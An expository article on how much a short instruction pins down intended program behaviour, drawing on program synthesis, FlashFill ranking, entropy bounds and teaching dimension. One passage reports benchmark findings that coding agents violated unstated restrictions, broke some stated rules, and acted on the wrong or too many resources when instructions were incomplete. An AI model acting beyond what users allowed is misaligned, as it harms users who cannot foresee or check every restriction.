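# How much of intended behaviour a short instruction can pin down

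## What it means for an instruction to pin down behaviour

A one- or two-sentence instruction to a computer rarely settles everything the computer will do. Many behaviours fit the same words, and the person giving the instruction usually wants only some of them. Computer scientists encountered this problem decades ago in program synthesis, which tries to generate programs automatically from descriptions of what they should do. It became common when people began giving whole tasks to coding agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit files. How far a short instruction pins down the intended behaviour depends on how many behaviours fit it and how many of the unwanted ones a reader can rule out by other means.

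### One request, four programs

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, discusses the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". At least four programs obey it:

| Program | Output for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] | Output for [3, 1, 2, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first copy of each number | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [3, 1, 2] |
| Keep the last copy of each number | [1, 3, 2, 4] | [3, 2, 1] |
| Keep one copy of each and sort the result | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [1, 2, 3] |
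| Drop every number that occurs more than once | [1, 3, 4] | [3, 2] |

A user who tried only the left-hand list could not tell the first program from the third. The two programs give different outputs on the right-hand list, which makes it a *distinguishing input* for that pair. According to Lahiri, a typical language model responds with the first program, which is acceptable unless the user meant the fourth.

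The request here is the *specification*, meaning whatever the user supplies to convey what they want, such as a sentence, examples, tests, a formal condition or a long document. The *intended behaviour* is what the user would accept on every input that matters, including inputs they never thought about. The *consistent set*, which synthesis researchers also call the version space, contains every program that satisfies the specification. *Latitude* is the freedom the specification leaves, measured by the number of meaningfully different behaviours in that set. Two programs with different code but identical behaviour count once. If N behaviours remain and are equally likely, the latitude is log₂ N bits, so the four programs above leave two bits.

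In practice, nobody treats all the behaviours consistent with an instruction as equally likely. A *prior* is the probability a reader assigns to each behaviour before reading the instruction, and a language model learns one from its training data. *No, LLM is not going to replace software engineers, here's why* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "build me a login page" and gets the login page that is most probable given the many already written. The prior affects which program the model writes, but the other programs are still consistent with the instruction, and a user with unusual needs may want one of them.

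A *clarification query* asks the user a question whose answer eliminates possible behaviours, such as "should [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] become [1, 3, 4]?" Answering yes leaves one of the four programs, and answering no leaves the other three. Lahiri stresses that only the user can answer, because no one else has authority on what they meant. Programmers ask each other such questions all the time, which is why Marc Brooker (2025), on Marc's Blog, describes a specification as a loop of conversation.

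### Freedom, omission and disobedience

Suppose the agent gives three users the same program, the one that sorts. The first user only wants to count the distinct numbers, so the order doesn't matter. The second needed the original order but didn't think to mention it, so the program follows the instruction but is useless to them. The third wrote "keep the original order", so the agent disobeyed the instruction.

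Software engineers deliberately leave harmless latitude in specifications. *Designing Specifications* (2015), an MIT course text, gives the example of a function that must return a position where a given value occurs in a list. If the value occurs twice, an implementation that searches from the front and one that searches from the back return different positions, and both are correct. The text describes a specification as a region in the space of all possible programs. The implementor can choose any program in that region, for instance to make the code faster, and a stronger specification makes the region smaller. The text also warns against specifications that are too strong. For example, a function can't guarantee that it will open a file, because the program may lack permission to open it.

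*Underspecification* is the harmful kind, in which the user omits a requirement they have, so behaviours they would reject still satisfy the specification. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of omitting restrictions on what an agent may do. They adapted 48 computer tasks and wrote a complete version of each, then removed selected information or made it vague, and scored every run against the complete version. They ran five models in four harnesses, the software that feeds a model its context and carries out its commands. When every restriction was stated, 98.7% of runs complied, compared with 4.7% when the relevant restrictions were left out. The share of runs that finished the work barely changed, from 77.0% to 77.5%, so a user who checked only whether the work was finished would not have noticed the violations.

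Those agents did not disobey, at least under the definition in Williams College's *Specifications* (2020), by which a program satisfies a specification if and only if the specification permits everything the program does. The disobedience in *AM-Bench* is the 1.3% of fully informed runs in which the agent broke a rule it had been given. For some of the tasks, it seems fair to expect a sensible assistant to stay away from protected data without a rule, but that is a criticism of the agent's prior. The 4.7% also does not estimate how often ordinary requests go wrong, because *AM-Bench* put restricted tools within the agents' reach, so there was always a hidden rule to break.

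The remedies also differ. If an instruction leaves something out, adding words or asking a clarifying question can fix it. Neither helps much if the agent ignores the words it already has, and both are wasted effort if the user doesn't mind which program the agent returns.

### Ambiguous wording and missing information

An instruction is ambiguous when its wording has more than one reasonable reading. "Remove duplicates" is ambiguous because "remove" can apply to the extra copies or to every copy. An instruction has missing information when it leaves out necessary wording. Huang, Li and colleagues classed both as underspecification but tested them separately. In one of their tasks, the complete request asks for the number of lines in a file, the ambiguous version asks for a suitable summary of the file, and the version with missing information names the file without saying what to produce.

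When a restriction was worded ambiguously, 46.6% of runs complied with it, compared with 4.7% when it was left out. A reader can at least see that a vague phrase needs settling, whereas a request that omits a rule about private data seems complete. Some omissions are obvious, though, such as when a message names a file and asks for nothing.

A request can also be unambiguous but leave out facts needed to answer it. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this case and explicitly sets ambiguity aside. It measures the missing information as the smallest number of unknown facts that would together determine the answer, whatever the answer turns out to be. In its example, a player must name an animal and knows only that it can swim, so it could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. To tell all four apart, the player must know whether it has gills,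 whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. No two of these facts are enough, although knowing that it has gills would identify the shark. If the four animals are equally likely, there are only two bits of uncertainty, so a person may have to supply more facts than there are bits of uncertainty.

The harm done by a missing detail depends on the rest of the instruction and the situation. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents incomplete instructions for operating live software systems. Agents could recover from weak wording about the purpose when only one resource could be the target. They were most likely to act on the wrong thing or on too much when the instruction failed to identify the target. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in failures on 33 benchmark tasks. Without information about the expected output, agents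 produced work that was correct under some interpretation but fell short of what the user needed.

### Why start from program synthesis

*Program Synthesis*, by Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, defines the field as the task of automatically finding a program that satisfies the user's intent as expressed in a specification. It names two standing difficulties, the ambiguity of that intent and the enormous number of programs to search. CMU's program-analysis notes list several forms a specification can take, including logical formulas, input-output pairs, recorded traces, demonstrations and partly written programs. The field is useful here because synthesizers often search a *domain-specific language* (DSL), a deliberately restricted programming language in which one can count the programs that fit the specification.

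Suppose a toy language has three operations (keep first copies, keep last copies, drop all repeated numbers) and each program can optionally sort its result. That makes six programs, but keeping first copies and sorting gives the same result as keeping last copies and sorting, so there are five distinct behaviours, one more than the table above lists. All five fit the English request, which leaves a latitude of about 2.3 bits. If the user adds the example that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should become [1, 2, 3, 4], two behaviours still fit and the latitude falls to one bit. A second example, [3, 1, 2, 1] becoming [3, 1, 2], leaves only keeping first copies without sorting. The same method applies to practical languages, though the sets of behaviours are vastly larger. Nobody can enumerate what fits an English sentence addressed to a general-purpose agent, so researchers have to estimate latitude from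 what agents do.

### The dispute over detailed specifications

Gabriella Gonzalez (2026) argues in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* that filling the gaps in short instructions by writing longer ones saves no work, because a document precise enough to generate a working program reliably must turn into code or something that closely resembles it. Her test case is Symphony, an OpenAI system that assigns coding agents to the open tasks on a project board. OpenAI published it as a specification for other people's agents to implement. Gonzalez found that the specification contains database layouts written out as prose, arithmetic formulas, and a start-up routine in pseudocode. It is already a sixth as long as the accompanying program. When she asked the coding agent Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell, the result had several bugs, and even after fixes it ran silently without progress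 on a request to create an empty repository.

OpenAI engineers Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) report in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* that their agent Codex built Symphony from its specification in one attempt, and later succeeded in five more languages. They used the extra builds to find ambiguities in the specification. This is a practical method, because where independent implementations differ, the text has left a choice open. They left some choices open deliberately. For example, the specification doesn't prescribe a single policy for approvals or sandboxing.

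Neither story is strong evidence. The engineers do not define success, and they kept revising the specification, so their builds and Gonzalez's may have started from different texts. Gonzalez does not separate bugs caused by gaps in the document from bugs caused by failures to follow it, and only the gaps bear on her thesis. Her second example, the data format YAML, has the same weakness. YAML has a very detailed specification with its own test suite, and she observes that most implementations still don't conform fully. But an implementation that violates a written rule fails to follow the specification, and a longer one might not have helped. The figure of one sixth is also awkward for her thesis, because five sixths of the program's length had no counterpart in the text, though she would answer that the text did not work.

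The main reply is that much of the missing detail is either obvious or does not matter to the user, so nobody needs to write it. Hillel Wayne, in *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, points out that a specification describes a set of programs, and code is one program in that set. He calls a specification sufficient when the user would be satisfied with any reasonable program in the set. Someone who asks for a tool to convert miles to kilometres has not chosen a programming language, a layout, or a conversion factor of 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609, but has nothing to add if any of these would do. *The Spec-Code Gap* applies the idea to pricing an order. The user adds that discounts come before tax, then that totals round to the nearest cent with shipping separate, and stops there because any program that follows these rules is acceptable.

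However, Wayne's definition is demanding. He suggests that a user who is happy with whatever the agent produces has written a sufficient specification, but liking one program is weaker evidence than being willing to accept every program the specification allows, because the user may have been lucky. The definition also depends heavily on the word "reasonable". Wayne uses it to exclude a converter that also mines cryptocurrency, which no one would think to forbid, so his test already assumes a reader with sound defaults. He agrees with Gonzalez that programmers will still have to write the specifications.

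Formal notation doesn't settle the question in favour of either of them. Wayne's earlier *What is a "Specification"?* (2021) defines the maximum of a set of numbers in one line, as a member that no other member exceeds. The definition is short and exact, though he concedes that it omits the empty set. Lahiri's two lines of formal conditions for the fourth reading of "remove duplicates" are no shorter than a program that does it. They also leave the order of the result open, and they would accept [1, 1, 3, 4] as the answer for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], even though it contains a duplicate. For larger systems, Livshits judges in *The Specification Spectrum* that a complete formal specification is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. This supports Gonzalez where the user needs a proof of correctness. Most users need less than that, and Stack Overflow's *The right amount of spec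 for agentic development* recommends less detail for exploration and more where one agent's output feeds another.

To establish her claim in general, Gonzalez would need to show that when a specification is much shorter than the code, the programs that fit it regularly include some the user would reject, and that a capable reader cannot predict which ones the user would reject. Failures to follow written rules would not count as evidence. Her opponents would need to show that when many programs are built independently from the same short specification, users accept nearly all of them after checking unusual inputs as well as common ones.

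## How many behaviours a short instruction leaves open

Gonzalez and her critics disagree about how much of a program a short text can determine. Part of that question is arithmetic, because a text of limited length can distinguish only a limited number of behaviours, however capable the reader is.

### The counting bound

Suppose an instruction is a string of n bits, and the reader always responds to the same string in the same way. There are 2ⁿ such strings, so an instruction can select among at most 2ⁿ behaviours, which is 1,024 when n is 10.

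When some behaviours are more likely than others, the right measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, the average of log₂(1/q), where q is the probability of each behaviour. For N equally likely behaviours the entropy is log₂ N, the same as the latitude, and uneven probabilities make it smaller. Let H(B) be the entropy of the intended behaviour B before the reader sees the instruction M, and let H(B|M) be the entropy that remains on average afterwards. The difference between the two is the information that M carries about B. It can't exceed the entropy of M itself, which is at most n bits, so

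H(B|M) ≥ H(B) − n.

In the toy language with five ways to remove duplicates, H(B) is 2.3 bits if all five are equally likely, so one yes-or-no answer leaves at least 1.3 bits of uncertainty on average. If the user confirms that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should become [1, 3, 2, 4], no uncertainty remains, because only one of the five behaviours, keeping the last copy of each item, gives that result. But the user will say no four times out of five, which leaves two bits of uncertainty among the other four behaviours.

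The bound matters much more for larger sets of behaviours. A program that takes a 16-bit input and answers yes or no has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible inputs. It can answer each one either way, so there are 2^65,536 possible behaviours. If they are all equally likely, H(B) is 65,536 bits.

Comparing this with an English instruction requires an estimate of how many bits a sentence carries. Claude Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, made one by having people guess a text one letter at a time, since a letter that the reader can predict carries little information. In one passage the guesser got 89 of 129 letters right. Shannon put ordinary literary English at roughly one bit per letter, so a 300-character sentence carries about 300 bits. Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, give his lower and upper bounds as 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, which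 would put the sentence at 180 to 390 bits. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the exercise with language models and got an estimate within Shannon's bounds when the models had 100 characters of context. Their estimate kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, so a sentence at the end of a long document probably carries somewhat less.

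A 300-bit instruction leaves at least 65,236 of the 65,536 bits unspecified. The exact number of bits per character of English hardly matters, because 300 characters would carry only about 1,430 bits even if all 27 of Shannon's symbols (the letters and the space) were equally likely at every position. Some of a sentence's bits also don't help specify the program, since the choice between "remove" and "delete" usually doesn't affect which program is meant.

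Later processing can't recover information that the wording lost. *Position* (2026), which argues that natural language should not fully replace formal languages, models the path from idea to result as a chain. The user envisions an output, settles on a task that several outputs would satisfy, and describes the task in words, and a system then generates a result from those words. Each step depends only on the one before it, so the result can't carry more information about the user's original idea than the words did. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) describes the consequence for systems that check code against a formal specification. If the user leaves a requirement out of the description and the specification therefore lacks it too, comparing the description with the specification won't reveal the omission.

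### Why people communicate anyway

People ask for functions of 16-bit inputs in very few words, such as "is the number even?" This works because people want almost none of the 2^65,536 possible behaviours. There are at most about 2^1,430 texts of 300 characters, so all but a vanishing fraction of the behaviours have no description that short. Those behaviours are arbitrary tables of yeses and noes. If users only ever wanted one of a million functions, each equally often, H(B) would be about 20 bits, and a 300-character sentence could easily identify the function they wanted.

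The quantity that matters is therefore H(B) under a realistic prior, which nobody knows for general requests. Some evidence suggests that spreadsheet users' intentions cluster. In *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples*, Ellis and Gulwani consider a user who gives one example, turning "Missing page numbers, 1993" into "1993". The user might want the first number, the last number, the first number after a comma, or the text "1993" every time. On the next row, "64-67, 1995", taking the first number would return "64". That program is less likely to be the intended one, because users typically want outputs of one kind, such as all years or all names. When Ellis and Gulwani built preferences of this sort into their synthesizers, the synthesizers chose the right program more often.

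When a reader's prior is concentrated on a few behaviours, a user needs to supply little information to specify a likely behaviour and more to specify an unlikely one. A behaviour with prior probability q takes about log₂(1/q) bits to specify. If a reader gives 90% probability to "remove duplicates" meaning "keep the first copies", a user who wants that needs to supply only 0.15 bits beyond the request. A user who wants to drop every copy of any repeated number, which the reader considers 1% likely, needs 6.6 bits. The counting bound still applies to this user, who has to write a longer instruction.

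### What one example leaves open

FlashFill is an Excel feature that learns string edits from examples. The user types the desired result for a row or two, and FlashFill fills in the rest of the column. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes the algorithm and the domain-specific language it searches. Programs in this language join fixed text to pieces copied from the input, and there are many ways to specify where a copied piece begins and ends.

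In *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, Singh and Gulwani count the programs that fit a single example. A user wants to add "Mr." before each name in a column and gives the example of "Roger" becoming "Mr. Roger". The "M" must be fixed text, because the input contains no M. The "r" in "Mr." could be fixed text, or the program could copy it from either the capital R or the final r in the name. FlashFill finds more than 10³ expressions that copy this "r" and more than 10⁴ that copy "Roger". Combining them gives over 10⁷ programs that fit the example.

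Every program that copies the "r" in "Mr." from the name "Roger" is wrong. One that lowercases the first letter of the name will turn "Simon" into "Ms. Simon". One that lowercases the fifth letter from the end will do the same, since Simon has five letters like Roger, but for "Benjamin" the first program writes "Mb." and the second "Mj." If the user adds "Mr. Simon" as a second example, that rules out every program that copies the "r", because "Simon" doesn't contain one.

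Tasks that also require table lookups leave far more programs possible. Singh and Gulwani tested 50 such tasks, mostly from Excel help forums, in *Learning Semantic String Transformations from Examples* (2012). In one, a shopkeeper computes selling prices from a table of costs and a table of markups. The "30" in the first result could be fixed text, the markup for strollers, the identical markup for another item, or the last two characters of the product code S30.

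| Specification | Programs that fit | Bits to pick one, if all are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| "Roger" becomes "Mr. Roger" | more than 10⁷ | 23 |
| Examples for 50 tasks in the 2012 tests, typical range | 10¹⁰ to 10³⁰ | 33 to 100 |
| Extreme case mentioned by Ellis and Gulwani | about 10¹⁰⁰ | 332 |

Singh and Gulwani measured the counts for the 50 tasks, whereas Ellis and Gulwani give 10¹⁰⁰ as an order of magnitude that could occur in practice. These counts depend on the DSL as well as the example. A general-purpose language contains infinitely many programs that fit any example, if only because a programmer can always add lines that do nothing.

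### How choices multiply

The totals are so large because writing a program involves several choices, and almost any combination of them works. One of Gulwani's tasks turns "(425)-706-7709" into "425-706-7709". A program can find the "706" as the second number, as the second-to-last run of letters and digits, or as the text between the first and last hyphens. It can also divide the output differently, for instance by copying "-706" whole or by printing the hyphen and then copying "706".

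The output has 12 characters with 11 gaps between them, so there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways to cut it into pieces. Suppose for simplicity that a program can produce each piece in ten ways. The first piece then has ten options, and each gap has eleven, because the program can either continue the current piece or start a new one in any of ten ways. The total is 10 × 11¹¹, or nearly 3 × 10¹² programs. No synthesizer could list them all in the fraction of a second that a spreadsheet user will wait.

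It doesn't need to, because the programs share their parts. The output has only 78 possible pieces, one for each pair of a start and a later end, and with ten ways to produce each piece there are 780 entries. FlashFill stores them in a graph whose nodes are positions in the output. Each edge is a piece, labelled with the ways to produce it. Every path from the beginning of the output to the end, with one option chosen on each edge, is a program.

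*PBD using version space algebra*, by Lau and colleagues, presents a way to build complex version spaces, which are sets of programs consistent with the user's examples, from simple ones using operators such as union and join. A union collects alternatives, so the number of programs and the storage both add. A join combines independent choices, so the number of programs multiplies while the storage only adds. For example, a program that copies text needs a start position and an end position. If there are 100 expressions for each, 200 stored entries represent 10,000 ways to copy the text.

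When the user supplies another example, the synthesizer builds the set for that example and intersects it with the existing one, again without listing the members of either. In Singh and Gulwani's 2012 tests, structures of size roughly 100 to 2,000 represented the 10¹⁰ to 10³⁰ expressions. Intersecting two structures can in theory square the size, but in those tests it usually reduced it. Compact storage makes it feasible to search the consistent set and rank its members, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about what the user intended.

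### Different programs with the same output

Counting programs overstates how much an instruction leaves open, because many of the programs do the same thing. For example, a program can print "Mr. " with its trailing space in eight ways, either as one fixed piece of text or as several adjacent pieces, and all eight give the same output for every possible input.

Other programs would give different results on some inputs but agree on all the data the user has. Gulwani describes a forum user who wanted to extract codes such as 865-000-0000 from untidy lines of text. An expert first suggested taking the 12 characters after the first "]", which failed on a line without a bracket, and then three characters before the first hyphen and eight after it, which failed on a line containing the name GEDA-MARY. Finally the expert searched for three characters, a hyphen, three characters, a hyphen and four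 characters, and the user was satisfied. A program that accepted only digits in those places, or one that required 865 at the start, would have behaved differently on some inputs, but perhaps not on any row of this spreadsheet.

Gulwani concludes that a spreadsheet synthesizer need not find a unique program, as long as all the remaining programs agree on the rows in the sheet. His tool checks this by running them all on every row and highlighting any row that gets more than one output. There are often far fewer distinct outputs than programs. For a user who wants the city from each address in a column, Singh and Gulwani report over 10⁶ expressions that extract "Cambridge" from the first row. Taking the text between the first and second commas works on all four rows, and so does taking the text between the first and last, because each address has two commas. Taking the third word fails on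 the second row, where it returns "Los" instead of "Los Angeles".

How reassuring this is depends on what the user does next. A user who only needs to convert one column can ignore differences that never show up in it, but someone who reuses the program on next month's data can't, since an address with three commas may arrive. Even within one sheet, differences can be hard to spot. *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, by Mayer, Soares and colleagues, quotes the Excel author John Walkenbach, who warned that most of the data FlashFill extracts will be fine but that users may miss the exceptions unless they examine the results very carefully.

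### Growth with the size of the task

Nobody can count the behaviours that fit a request for a whole application, but a simple model shows how the chance of matching the user's intent falls as more decisions are left open. Suppose the instruction leaves m decisions unsettled, such as how to sort a list or what to do with an empty file. The reader fills in each one with a default, which is what the user wanted with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all m defaults are right is then pᵐ. With p = 0.95 and m = 50, this is about 0.08.

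| Chance that each default is right | All right, 10 unsettled decisions | All right, 50 unsettled decisions | Most decisions that can stay unsettled for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 68 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 692 |

The last column helps determine how long an instruction must be. With p = 0.95, a user has to state 37 decisions in a 50-decision task to have an even chance of getting everything right, and 487 in a 500-decision task. So for a given quality of default, the instruction has to grow almost as fast as the task. Better defaults can make the instruction much shorter. At p = 0.999, the 500-decision task needs no further detail for an even chance.

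Stating decisions one by one is also inefficient when most of the defaults are right. If each decision is a yes-or-no choice and the default is right with probability p = 0.95, the decision's entropy is only 0.29 bits, so 50 decisions amount to about 14 bits of uncertainty. A user who knew all the defaults could list only the exceptions, two or three on average. But users seldom know the defaults until they see the result.

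Independence is the model's weakest assumption. Suppose 90% of users are conventional and each default suits them with probability 0.99, while the other 10% have unusual needs and each default suits them with probability 0.59. The average is still 0.95, but the chance that all 50 defaults are right is now about 54%. Most of the wrong decisions fall on the unusual users, who each get around 20. If the defaults are always all right together or all wrong together, the chance is 95%. If every user wants at least one exception, it is zero. We therefore can't predict how often a whole task comes out right from the accuracy of single decisions unless we also know how the errors cluster. When errors do cluster, one sentence explaining that a project is unusual may correct many defaults at once.

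A model can also repeat the same error across attempts, which makes wrong defaults harder to notice. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) sampled programs from language models for underspecified versions of standard coding tasks. Inconsistency among the programs was 2.79 times as high as for the original tasks. But for 50.3% to 73.0% of the underspecified tasks from MBPP, a set of programming problems, all ten samples behaved indistinguishably. Drawing up to 25 samples did not reliably produce the right interpretation either. This suggests that comparing builds from a single agent, as OpenAI's engineers did with Symphony, overlooks many gaps. The variety in a model's answers is also a poor measure of how much an instruction leaves open, since the model may return one behaviour every time even when many others fit.

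### Tolerating errors

The pᵐ model counts a result with one wrong decision as a failure, but users are often more forgiving. *Rate-distortion theory*, a branch of information theory, gives the fewest bits needed when the receiver may get some things wrong. One chooses a measure of error, called the distortion, and the largest acceptable average distortion D. The rate R(D) is the least information about the intended behaviour that a result can carry and still meet that limit.

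For yes-or-no decisions that are equally likely to go either way, with distortion measured as the share of wrong decisions, the formula is R(D) = 1 − h(D) bits per decision. Here h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities D and 1 − D. Getting all of 50 such decisions right takes 50 bits. If 10% may be wrong, about 27 bits are enough, because h(0.1) is about 0.47. Tolerating five errors therefore nearly halves the information the user must supply. Good defaults reduce it further. If each default is right with probability 0.95 and the user can accept 5% errors, the defaults are already accurate enough and the user doesn't need to supply any more information.

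Short instructions depend much more on a good prior than on the user's tolerance for errors. Tolerating errors helps little with arbitrary functions of 16-bit inputs, because spreading 300 bits over 65,536 answers leaves less than 0.005 bits for each. Solving the formula for D gives about 0.46, so even the best 300-bit description would get only about 54% of the answers right, compared with 50% for guessing.

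Leaving open details the user doesn't care about also saves bits, and none of the permitted results is an error. *Position* calls this *indifferent underspecification*. In the toy language, a user who doesn't care about order needs to convey only whether one copy of each repeated number should remain, which takes just under one bit instead of 2.3.

The choice of distortion measure matters because a count of wrong decisions weights them all equally, while a user might accept five odd column widths but not one deleted file. If the measure gives the deletion a very large weight, the instruction has to use its bits to rule that out first.

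### The fewest examples that settle a target

The counting bound applies to any message, and a related measure applies to messages made up of examples. Goldman and Kearns (1992) defined the *teaching dimension* of a class of concepts as the smallest number of examples a helpful teacher needs to identify any target in the class. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) gives the formal version. A teaching set for a target is a set of labelled examples consistent with that target and no other member of the class. Each target has a smallest teaching set, and the teaching dimension is the size of the largest of these.

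A teacher can need very few examples to pin down a rule, even when there are many possible rules. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) gives the example of a threshold, a rule that answers yes to every number above some cut-off. A teacher needs two examples, one just below the cut-off and one just above. If there are 1,000 possible cut-offs, a learner who has to find the right one by asking about numbers needs about ten questions, halving the range each time. The teacher needs fewer examples because they already know the cut-off and can choose numbers on either side of it.

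For rules that combine several conditions with "and", the number of examples needed generally grows with the number of conditions. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* (2011) gives Goldman and Kearns's result as min(r + 2, n + 1), where n is the number of yes-or-no features and r is the number that the rule mentions. Suppose a user wants to archive files that are old, large and unshared, and each file has 20 such features. Two files that should be archived and match only on those three features show that the other 17 don't matter. Three more files that shouldn't be archived, each failing a different condition and meeting the other two, show that all three conditions are required. That makes five examples, and each further condition generally adds one.

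For the class of all yes-or-no functions of a 16-bit input, the teaching dimension is 65,536, because if the teacher leaves out any input, two functions still fit. A single rule that is hard to teach can also make the teaching dimension large. For example, a class might contain the rules that flag exactly one of n items, together with the rule that flags nothing. One example identifies any rule that flags an item, but the teacher has to show all n items to identify the rule that flags nothing, which a user could state as "flag nothing".

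The same trade-off affects DSL design. As Singh and Gulwani point out, a more expressive language can help with more tasks but generally needs more examples to identify the intended one. Teaching dimension can overestimate how many are needed, because it requires certainty for the hardest target and uses no prior. With a ranking that preferred simpler programs, 35 of the 50 tasks in the 2012 tests needed only one example, and none needed more than three. Teaching dimension can also underestimate the number, because it assumes a teacher who knows the whole class and picks the most informative examples. Gulwani found that his tool typically needed one round of interaction if the user began with an example of each input format (usually one to three formats). But he did not expect users to choose representative examples at the start, and some tasks took up to four rounds.

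## Ranking functions: choosing among programs that all fit

FlashFill may find ten million programs that fit a single example, but it can fill the column with the output of only one. The simplest policy is to take the first program the search finds and let the user add examples if the result is wrong. *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization* (2026) describes this as typical of programming by example, which is program synthesis from a few input-output pairs. Under this policy, the choice depends on the order of the search, which may have nothing to do with what users want. A *ranking function* instead gives every program a score, and the synthesizer returns the consistent program with the highest one. According to *Quantitative Programming by Examples* (2019), the default ranking in such a system is often highly tuned to pick the program whose results on new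 data a user would expect. Ranking also decides whether a product is usable. *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples* reports that Microsoft refused to ship FlashFill until it could learn common tasks from one example.

### Preferring the shortest program

One obvious way to rank programs is to prefer short, simple ones. Singh and Gulwani describe an early FlashFill ranking that gave higher rank to programs with fewer joined pieces and simpler classes of characters.

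The preference for the shortest consistent program has a Bayesian reading. Suppose each program is a string of bits, in an encoding where no program is the beginning of another, and a program of length L has prior probability 2⁻ᴸ. The shortest consistent program is then the most probable one. For a program with prior probability q, the user has to supply log₂(1/q) bits, which here equals L. Designers can reduce this number for common requests by giving common operations short codes, but rarer operations then need longer ones.

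An example eliminates the programs that contradict it and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. If one program is ten bits shorter than another and both fit, it is 1,024 times as probable both before and after the example. A user who wants the longer program has to find an example on which the shorter one fails.

Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, prove a version of this for a synthesizer that keeps asking the user for outputs until one behaviour has more than half of the remaining probability. It returns the wrong behaviour if and only if some behaviour with a higher prior than the intended one fits every answer. They also bound the number of answers. If the intended behaviour has prior probability q, no more than a half, and each answer is guaranteed to carry at least γ bits, the process stops after at most

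⌊(1/γ) log₂(1/(2q))⌋ + 1

answers. An answer is guaranteed to carry one bit when no possible answer has a probability above a half. In that case, a behaviour with a prior of one in a thousand takes at most nine answers, and one in a million takes at most 19.

Chan and Cotterell add up the probabilities of programs that behave alike on a sample of inputs. This can change which behaviour is chosen. Suppose one behaviour has a single program with probability 20%, and another has five programs with probability 6% each. Ranking the programs individually would select the first behaviour, although the second is more probable, at 30%.

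Taken literally, the shortest-program rule fails badly after one example, because the shortest program is often the one that prints the example's output on every row. Natarajan, Simmons and colleagues (2019) had to discard such programs before testing the rule in *Learning Natural Programs from a Few Examples in Real-Time*. The rule then ranked an intended program first in 37% of 640 tasks. It still fails in one case they give, where a user turns "[CCC-0001" into "[CCC-0001]". The shortest remaining program adds a closing bracket to every row, so a later row that already reads "[CCC-002]" gets a second one.

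### Learning the ranking from past tasks

In one of Singh and Gulwani's tasks, a user turns "Mark Sipser" into "M.Sipser". The program has to copy the "M" from the input, because printing it as fixed text would turn the next name, "Louis Johnson", into "M.Johnson". In another task, the "r" in "Mr. Roger" has to be fixed text, because copying it from the input would produce "Ms. Simon" instead of "Mr. Simon". A rule that copies text whenever possible, or one that always treats single letters as fixed text, therefore gets only one of the two tasks right.

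Singh and Gulwani solve this by adding up several weak clues. The clues in this table are theirs, but the weights are invented for illustration. Fixed text scores zero, so the program copies a letter only if the total is positive.

| Clue | Copying "r" from the "R" in "Roger" | Copying "M" from "Mark" |
|---|---|---|
| The piece is one character long | −1 | −1 |
| There is fixed text on both sides | −1 | 0 |
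| Copying changes the case | −1 | 0 |
| The piece is a capital letter in the output | 0 | +1 |
| Programs often extract the first capital letter | +1 | +1 |
| Total | −2 | +1 |

The real ranking function gives a program with features g₁ to gₘ the score f = w₀ + w₁g₁ + … + wₘgₘ. Training on data sets the weights w.

Scoring every program individually would take too long, so Singh and Gulwani learn a ranking for each level of the graph in which FlashFill stores its programs. At the lowest level, they rank the ways to mark where a copied piece begins and ends, mainly by how common each pattern is. At the middle level, they rank the ways to produce one piece of the output, comparing the best copy with fixed text. At the top level, they rank whole paths through the graph, using the number of pieces and their scores. An algorithm similar to Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm keeps only the best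 path to each position in the output. For the 12-character output discussed earlier, the synthesizer would score the 780 stored entries and then compare paths over 78 edges.

The method automatically labels training programs as correct or incorrect, using the five examples that came with each task. A program that fits all five counts as correct, and a program that fits one of them but not all five counts as incorrect. This assumes that five examples are enough to exclude every wrong program.

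The training objective asks only that some correct program should outrank every incorrect one. The loss, which training tries to minimize, is

L = Σ sign(highest score of an incorrect program − highest score of a correct program),

summed over the examples. Suppose the correct programs score 9 and 2, and the incorrect ones score 8 and 7. This example contributes −1, the best possible value, even though a correct program came last. An objective that tried to lift all correct programs above all incorrect ones would keep adjusting the weights for the sake of the program that scored 2, which the user will never see. Because the sign and the maximum change abruptly, Singh and Gulwani replace them with smooth approximations and then improve the weights in small steps, starting from 1,000 random settings.

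They tested the method on 175 tasks from the Excel team and help forums. The average number of examples needed fell from 4.17 with the early simplicity ranking to 1.48 with the learned one. In one random split with 123 test tasks, the learned ranking needed only one example for 91 tasks (74%), while the simplicity ranking never succeeded with just one. The simplicity ranking used all five available examples on 72 tasks, so its true average is probably higher than 4.17. Training on only a fifth of the tasks still brought the average down to 1.52, which suggests that the habits behind these requests are fairly uniform.

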